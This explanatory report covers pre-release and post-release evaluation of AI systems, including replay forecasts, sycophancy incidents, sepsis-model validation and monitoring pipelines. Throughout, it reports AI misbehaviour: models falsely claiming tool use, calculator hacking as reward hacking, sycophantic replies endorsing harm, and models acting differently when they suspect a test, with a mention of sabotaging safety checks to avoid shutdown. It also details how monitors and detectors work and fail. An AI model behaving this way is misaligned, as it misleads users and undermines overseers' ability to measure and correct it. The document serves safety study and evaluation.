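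However, an altered model may fail differently from the original. If the altered chatbot always names the adult dose, while the original's rare mistakes come from confusing milligrams with millilitres, the estimate may leave out most of the real danger. The experiments also mostly used models much smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Several of the methods require access to a model's weights or exact word probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on a commercial model unless the developer cooperates.

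### Inputs that nobody tested

The 3/n rule and the tail forecast both assume that each kind of question is as common in the test as in real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The requests within each set resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Kaur acknowledges that the sets may still be a fair sample of what attackers send, but finding no failures on them doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

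A test can miss an important failure even if the chain draws its questions fairly. Suppose one customer in 5,000 gives a child's weight in stones, and the chatbot gets half of those doses wrong. A random sample of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including no such customer, but a million uses would include about 200 of them and lead to about 100 wrong doses. If the sample included none, its ten worst scores would all come from people who used kilograms, so the line through them could not predict the errors with stones.

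Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs from a small trial release or from past use. They did not study what happens when the inputs change, though they expect attackers to adapt to the model and people to find new uses for it. The next section describes a method built on real conversations.

### What participants cannot notice and what they must supply

Participants are unlikely to detect failures this rare by using the system. Someone who asked the pharmacy chatbot ten questions every day would see a one-in-100,000 error about once every 27 years. Workshop participants who saw 1,000 answers between them would have about a 1% chance of seeing one.

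Every method in this section starts with a definition of the failure, and a statistician may not know which failures to define. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a cold remedy for their child and then about a painkiller, and both contain paracetamol. The chatbot could give the correct dose of each, even though the two together are too much for the child. A test that counts wrong doses would record both answers as safe, no matter how many questions it included. A pharmacist would be much more likely to think of this failure and could write the rule for counting it.

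The rule also has to be precise, because another model usually judges the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 100,000, about 99% of the flagged answers will be false alarms. Pharmacists could check the flagged answers in far less time than it would take to read every answer, but they would not find the failures the judge missed.

Parents can also help fill the gaps in the test, because they know that people write half in Polish, measure medicine with a kitchen spoon, or give a child's weight in stones. They don't need to know how common each habit is, because the chain can test each kind of question separately and look up its frequency later. Their opinion matters again once the chain has estimated the failure rate. At a million questions a day, one wrong dose in 100,000 means ten a day, and the chain and its customers may disagree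 about whether that is few enough.

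## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already runs a chatbot can estimate what people will ask the next version from records of what they asked the last one. In June 2026 OpenAI described *deployment simulation*, which replays those conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. The count is a forecast of the *misbehaviour rate*, which is how often a specified unwanted behaviour occurs, for example per 100,000 replies. Within weeks of the release, the company can compare the forecast with the model's actual behaviour.

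### The five steps

Suppose the pharmacy chain is about to switch its chatbot to a new model. It could simulate the switch using the steps that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out for OpenAI's models:

1. *Sample recent conversations.* The chain picks customers' messages at random from its records. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest. One might end with a father who has given his daughter's age and weight and asks how much syrup she needs.
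2. *Regenerate the next reply.* The new model answers the father instead of the old one.
3. *Audit the replies.* A program searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the chain's list.
4. *Freeze the measure and estimate rates.* The chain adds any new kinds to its list. It then fixes the instructions that another model, the judge, will use to decide whether a reply counts as, say, a wrong dose. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
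5. *Check the forecast.* After the switch, the same judge applies the same instructions to real replies.

The chain has to freeze the judge's instructions before the switch, because if it could redefine "wrong dose" afterward, it could make almost any forecast look right. But the frozen instructions can still be wrong. If they lead the judge to miss a certain kind of overdose, it will miss it both before and after the switch, and the forecast will seem accurate even though both figures are too low.

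### Testing the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, eleven of which involved content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search.

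The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

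The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Those prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

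Thirteen cases is a small sample, and some of the behaviours were very rare. For example, the simulation correctly forecast that extremist content would increase with GPT-5.1, but the forecast rise was from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. In a simulation of 200,000 replies, that would be about one extra reply.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

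| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time. The simulation was closer for 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

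That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have come out ahead without the made-up facts category, which it forecast badly. But its good forecast for lying about tools helped it almost as much as the bad one hurt it. The overall result is therefore weak evidence against the method, and not evidence in its favour.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, because a developer most needs a warning about large changes. But the developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

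The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts on six of the nine kinds of content that both methods covered (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough to plan with, but a developer cannot tell beforehand which forecast will be far off.

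### Calculator hacking

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in a way the developers did not intend. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, falling to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead, it became more common than before, at 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

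Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in the third step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later audited a simulation of that release and found that this would have revealed the behaviour in advance. A workshop participant would be very unlikely to suggest calculator hacking, and a tester would have needed to suspect it before writing a test.

However, this is a single success, and the researchers already knew what the audit should find. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, which made it easier to detect. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so nobody knows how often the audit would miss a subtler kind.

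### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service or because people start saying different things to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again in conversations it had already had with users. Any difference from the real rates, beyond chance, came from the simulation itself. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

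The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

Using only the most recent conversations might also improve the forecasts, because the rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between one model and the next. This is uncertain, since OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those weeks.

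### Simulating tools

In an ordinary chat, the next reply depends mostly on what is already in the conversation, which a replay can reproduce. An agent's next step also depends on files, web pages and other programs, which may have changed since the original session. If the pharmacy's agent checked the stock of an antibiotic in March, a replay in June would find a different stock level and might lead to a different order.

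A single session can involve hundreds of such steps, and rebuilding everything they depended on is often impractical. But connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The pharmacy's simulated agent might order real medicines or email a real patient.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For instance, if the new model ran the same command as the old one, the imitating model could return the same result.

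The researchers tested the simulation's realism by having GPT-5.4 compare real endings of sessions with simulated ones and pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. However, GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools, and a more capable judge might notice differences that it missed. The researchers also chose sessions for which they had a full copy of the code, which many companies would not have kept.

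OpenAI has continued to use replay. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated rates of disallowed content from similar user conversations, according to the system card (the safety report published with the model). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour from employees' coding sessions.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to have their anonymised chats released. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

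The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but should not rely on it for close comparisons between models.

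Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge recognise deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

### When a model recognises a test

Replay also addresses *evaluation awareness*, a problem in many other tests. This is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs that Mythos suspected a test to something Mythos chose to do.

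Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness in real use, in replayed conversations, and in conventional alignment and capability tests. Alignment tests check whether a model deceives or cheats, and capability tests check how well it does a task.

| | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the session as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 99–100% |
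| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Conventional tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a particular name. A replayed conversation contains such clues only if the user put them there. Some users did, and most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

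In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations. A more capable model might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own and suspect a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes how the model behaves. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 does not show whether its choices became better or worse when it suspected a test, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this.

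Developers still need artificial tests for situations that rarely occur in ordinary conversations. Replaying customers' questions about medicines, for example, would reveal little about whether a model would sabotage a safety check to avoid being switched off.

### The rarest failures it can find

OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could therefore misbehave five times a day in a way the simulation could not measure. Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting the estimate, much like the importance sampling described in the previous section.

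Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind. They assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred once in 35,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times on average, so on that assumption they could rule out new kinds more common than this but could have missed rarer ones.

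### What a replay leaves out

Past conversations cannot include uses that only the new model makes possible. If the new model can interpret a photograph of a rash and the old one could not, no stored conversation will show parents relying on that interpretation instead of calling a doctor. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities.

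The replay also stops after one reply. The father might respond to a correct dose by insisting that his daughter is big for her age, and the model might then raise the dose. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limitation may matter little for the behaviours in the study. But people also change how they use a chatbot over months, as they learn what it will agree to or stop checking its answers, and a longer replay of old conversations would not show this.

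The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A forecast for ChatGPT could therefore be accurate and still reveal little about the pharmacy's chatbot. The chain would have to replay its own past conversations, and a company launching its first chatbot would not have any.

As with red teaming, a judge that reads replies cannot detect harm outside the conversation, such as the closure of the chain's night desk.

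### Data from people nobody asked

Deployment simulation draws on conversations from far more people than any workshop could include, but OpenAI did not ask those people what they feared, which behaviours it should count or how many failures would be too many. It used conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information automatically.

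Users' past conversations contain things they might never mention in a workshop. A parent who gives a child's weight in stones probably doesn't think of this as a risk, but a random sample of conversations will include such parents in roughly their true proportion. But the sample leaves out anyone who refuses to share data, and people with the most sensitive questions may be especially likely to refuse. It also leaves out people who never use the chatbot but are harmed by how others use it.

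Stakeholders could help define what to count in the fourth step, because a judge can count any behaviour that somebody defines clearly enough. For example, a pharmacist could write the rule about two medicines that both contain paracetamol. The chain could then replay last month's conversations and count the replies that break the rule before deciding whether to switch models.

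## How systems change after release

A replay forecasts how one model will answer the kind of messages people sent last month. After the switch, the model, the tools around it and the messages can all change again, and each change makes some earlier findings outdated. The cause of the change determines which findings these are and who is likely to notice.

### Five causes of change

If the supplier updates the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot, the red team's transcripts, the estimated rate of wrong doses and the replay forecast will all describe a model that the chain no longer uses. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Williams and colleagues have since measured large changes in misbehaviour between versions of GPT-5. The chain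 may not know about an update, but it could find out by asking the chatbot the same few hundred questions every week, though this would reveal only the kinds of mistake those questions cover.

The chain can also change the system itself by adding tools or data. Suppose it connects the chatbot to patients' prescriptions. The model is the same, but a stranger might now be able to extract medical records by sending an email, an attack the first red team had no reason to test. The chain needs to add arrows to the hazard analysis diagram and update the impact assessment's answers about personal data. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an advanced model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools it has and what other systems it works with. The chain's engineers know about the change because they made it, but the model's developer may never find out.

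Some systems change because they store information from use. A chatbot with memory saves details from one conversation and adds them to later ones, so two customers can ask the same question and get different answers from the same model. A tester with a new account will not see how the chatbot treats someone who has confided in it for a year, but that person or a relative might notice the difference. If a system keeps learning from its users, findings about its behaviour gradually go out of date, with no update to announce.

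Users also find new uses for a system. OpenAI saw many more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in 2025 than a year earlier. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, warn that people's prompts and expectations keep changing as they gain experience with a model. An error rate measured on last year's questions may therefore be wrong for this year's, and an impact assessment may leave out what has become the main use. A company that keeps conversations can detect these changes by examining them.

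A change in a system's surroundings is the easiest to miss, because nobody has touched the system. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a children's syrup, a parent who follows the chatbot's old advice to give 5 ml will give twice the intended dose. That advice would still pass the chain's tests. A pharmacist unpacking the new bottles would probably notice the change before any engineer did.

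### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

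OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Staff experts spent time talking to the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
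| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new model | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that a model had to pass before release. The expert testers who were uneasy mostly talked about the model's tone and style.

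OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unexplained discomfort. It relied on the numbers, mainly because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early account of the fault also helps explain why the A/B test missed it. In the last stage of training, the model's answers are scored using several signals, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, such as better use of memory, may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself. In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the updated model using the same buttons, along with side-by-side preferences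 and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please people in the short term was likely to do well.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

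OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and comment directly. It would announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time because it expected few people to notice. In OpenAI's user forum, under *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person asked for a list of changes before each update and the option to refuse it. OpenAI had not promised that option. Its decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise to block a model over its behaviour.

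Many users took part in this release, but a thumbs-up doesn't record the reason for it. Someone might enjoy hearing that their plan to quit their job is brilliant and still not want their brother to get the same answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default. That would be an improvement only if people could explain their objections as well as vote.

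### The same model in different hospitals

A model can perform very differently in a new place even if the model itself never changes. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then used it.

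A common measure of a sepsis prediction model is the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's fact sheet put the figure for its model at 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found 63%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

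Part of the fall from about 80% to 63% came from how sepsis was measured, so the move to another hospital doesn't explain all of it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The original model scored 65% at the worst system and 84% at the best. The University of Michigan describes an earlier comparison in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.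 The model could presumably become less accurate at a hospital that opened a cancer ward, even if the software stayed the same.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. It performed better than the first at all four health systems, though its results still ranged from 82% to 92%. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so neither could safely have copied the other's setting. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alarms for each case that developed within 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

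A sepsis model can also change the data used to evaluate it. Researchers often identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, researchers are more likely to count the patient as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, so a large effect of this kind is less likely in their study.

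### How quickly capabilities grow

New models also make old assessments out of date because they can do more. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on tasks that mostly involve software are doubling about every 3.6 months.

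Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to about tenfold growth in a year. If the trend continues, a model that can do one-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that can do ten-hour tasks, so an assessment based on the first would describe a much weaker system. Even after six months, the time horizon would have grown about threefold. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that growth before 2024 was about threefold a year and predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown so far.

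In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A doubling time within 10% of 3.6 months would still mean growth of roughly 8-fold to 13-fold a year. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because consistently overestimating or underestimating how long people take could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

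Tenfold growth in a model's time horizon does not mean that the model is ten times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now well past 30 minutes, so their recent gains are of the harder kind.

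Success on tidy test problems may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task-length estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI manages at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest. If test results are a poor guide, the pharmacy chain should not assume that next year's chatbot could run its stockroom unsupervised. But it should still ask what the new model can do, because an assessment that assumed the chatbot could only answer questions may no longer hold.

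Improvements in AI affect the chain even if it never updates its own chatbot, because other people will have better models. A fraudster with a new model could write much more convincing emails to the old chatbot.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can keep forecasts current by releasing a system gradually and looking for trouble at each stage. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list three ways to do this for health products. In a silent shadow trial, the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. In a pilot, a few clinics use it. In a staged rollout, the developer gives it to a growing share of users.

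Suppose the pharmacy chatbot answers a million questions a day and a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000. If the chain sends only 1% of the questions to the new version, that version will answer 10,000 a day and make about one dangerous mistake instead of 100. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 63% on the first day and over 99% within five days. A staged release limits the damage while the chain collects evidence, provided somebody recognises the mistake.

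OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and GPT-4o passed it because a company can stage a release without knowing what to look for. A week-long stage is also too short to show whether pharmacists will still be checking the answers at the end of the year.

Shadow trials protect patients from a new system's mistakes, but they can also deprive patients of a system that works. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models silently at the same time, but they could not because the hospitals relied on the alarms to care for patients.

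### Changes approved in advance

Another approach, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices, is to approve planned changes in advance. A manufacturer might normally need new permission for a significant change to an authorised device, which is a poor fit for software that its maker wants to improve often. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask for approval of future changes when it applies to sell the device. It can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

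Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three parts of such a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The maker of a sepsis model might plan to readjust it every year to each hospital's recent patients. The method might require the model to score at least 80% on patients whose records were not used for the adjustment, and to do no worse than before in any age group. The assessment might consider whether extra alarms would lead nurses to ignore them. If the FDA agreed to the plan, the company could make these yearly adjustments, but a version for newborns would presumably fall outside it.

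The plan's main advantage is that the company has to define an acceptable result before it sees any results. It can't lower the standard to 75% because this year's version happened to score 76%. The plan also makes people think about change while the original evidence is fresh.

But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer intends to make. A new cancer ward would not trigger it, nor would doctors who start to rely on the alarm instead of examining patients. A plan also catches a fault only if its tests check for that fault. The GPT-4o update would probably have satisfied a plan made up of OpenAI's four usual checks. A maker of general-purpose models would also struggle to write a complete plan, because the effects of a change depend on uses that the maker cannot list.

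### When to ask people again

Other rules, such as Canada's, require a review when a system's functions or scope change. A pharmacy chatbot would need a review if it gained the ability to order medicines, but might not if parents started using it instead of seeing a doctor, because its functions would be the same.

It makes more sense to consult stakeholders again when a change affects something they were asked to judge than after every update, which would exhaust them and usually give them nothing new to say. The chain should do so if the chatbot gains the ability to take new actions, if it starts to affect different people, or if the staff who used to check its answers leave. Other reasons to consult them are records that show a new use and reports of a harm that nobody had listed. After an ordinary model update, the chain can first rerun its tests, then consult people if the results have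 changed in a way that matters to them.

Bratteteig and Verne object that a system may change after participants have judged it, but the same objection applies to anyone else's judgment of it. Another hospital could not have used the Michigan researchers' careful statistics to determine how accurate the sepsis model would be there. OpenAI's tests of earlier versions of GPT-4o could not show how the April version would behave.

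When a system changes, consultations with stakeholders are harder to repeat than automated tests. A company can rerun 10,000 test questions overnight, but it cannot reassemble 20 parents that quickly. Rapid growth in capabilities makes this worse, because people who discussed a chatbot that answered questions would need a new explanation before they could discuss one that orders medicines, and they might need another a year later.

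However, what people know about their own circumstances stays true after most updates. Two of the five causes of change, new uses and new surroundings, also begin with the people around the system. Nurses, for example, will know that they have started to ignore an alarm long before its manufacturer does, and the hospital can find out by asking them, without waiting for the next update.

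## Watching systems in use

*Post-deployment monitoring* means watching a released system, its use and its effects for signs of harm. For example, a hospital can ask its nurses whether they ignore an alarm, and it can also check how long they take to respond to each one. Monitoring relies on what has happened, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine the harm first, but people still have to notice the signs, work out what they mean and act on them.

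### Four places to look

The pharmacy chain could look for harm from its chatbot in four kinds of record.

| Source | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of conversations | The chatbot gave a wrong dose | Whether the parent followed the advice |
| Data from the chain's other systems | Many customers ring a pharmacist right after a chat | Why they rang, unless somebody asks |
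| Reports from users | A child became drowsy after a dose | People who never connect the illness with the chatbot |
| Public incident records | Another company's chatbot made the same mistake | Anything that nobody made public |

Different organisations hold these records. The model's supplier may see the chatbot's replies but not the phone calls, while the chain can count the calls but may not know that the supplier changed the model last week. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They also read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace a model's output after it leaves the developer, though the companies may do more than they publish.

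The usual tools for monitoring software are not enough for AI systems. A model's performance may decline while memory and processor use look normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing such systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use.

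### When most alerts are false

Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so companies have programs do most of the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of these programs. Fast filters check messages and replies in real time, slower programs examine whatever the filters flag, and others periodically search stored logs for problems the filters cannot detect.

As with the judges that check test answers, most alerts are false when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 35 in 100,000 replies misbehave, which is about how often GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable replies. In 10,000 replies, it would do the following:

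| | Misbehaving replies | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.15 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 0.35 | 9,986.5 |

The detector classifies 99.9% of the replies correctly, yet it raises about 10 false alerts for every 3 true ones. At a million replies a day, staff would have about 1,315 alerts to read. If each took two minutes, that would be 44 hours of work every day.

The company could make the detector less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the share of misbehaviour caught to 60%, staff would read only 310 alerts a day, of which 210 would be real. But the detector would miss 140 bad replies a day instead of 35, which might be acceptable for calculator hacking but not for overdoses.

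A second check can help more. If another program reviewed the original 1,315 alerts and passed on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff would receive about 284 true alerts and 50 false ones. Together, the two checks would catch 81% of the misbehaviour.

Counting alerts is also a poor way to measure misbehaviour. The first detector flags about 131 replies per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate. The company can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flagged replies and a sample of the rest.

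Monitoring programs can also miss whole kinds of problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose the double-strength children's syrup from the earlier example is now on sale, and a mother tells the chain that the chatbot's dose is twice the dose on the new label. The chain's detector has passed every wrong answer because it compares answers with a product sheet that still describes the old syrup.

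The next step is triage, in which staff decide whether a report is genuine and how urgent it is. One complaint could be a misreading, so staff search the logs. They find 400 similar answers since the new bottles arrived, and the possible harm is an overdose. The chain therefore stops the chatbot from answering questions about the syrup and contacts the customers before it knows the cause.

To find the cause, investigators need to know what information the chatbot had when it answered. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping technical records, such as users' messages and any changes to the system's permissions, and records of who approved what. If the chain had stored only the answers, it might have blamed the model. Its full records show that the model copied the sheet correctly and that nobody was responsible for updating it.

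The chain corrects the sheet and makes a rule that no medicine of a different strength can go on sale until somebody has updated its sheet. It adds questions about the syrup to its regular tests and watches for further complaints.

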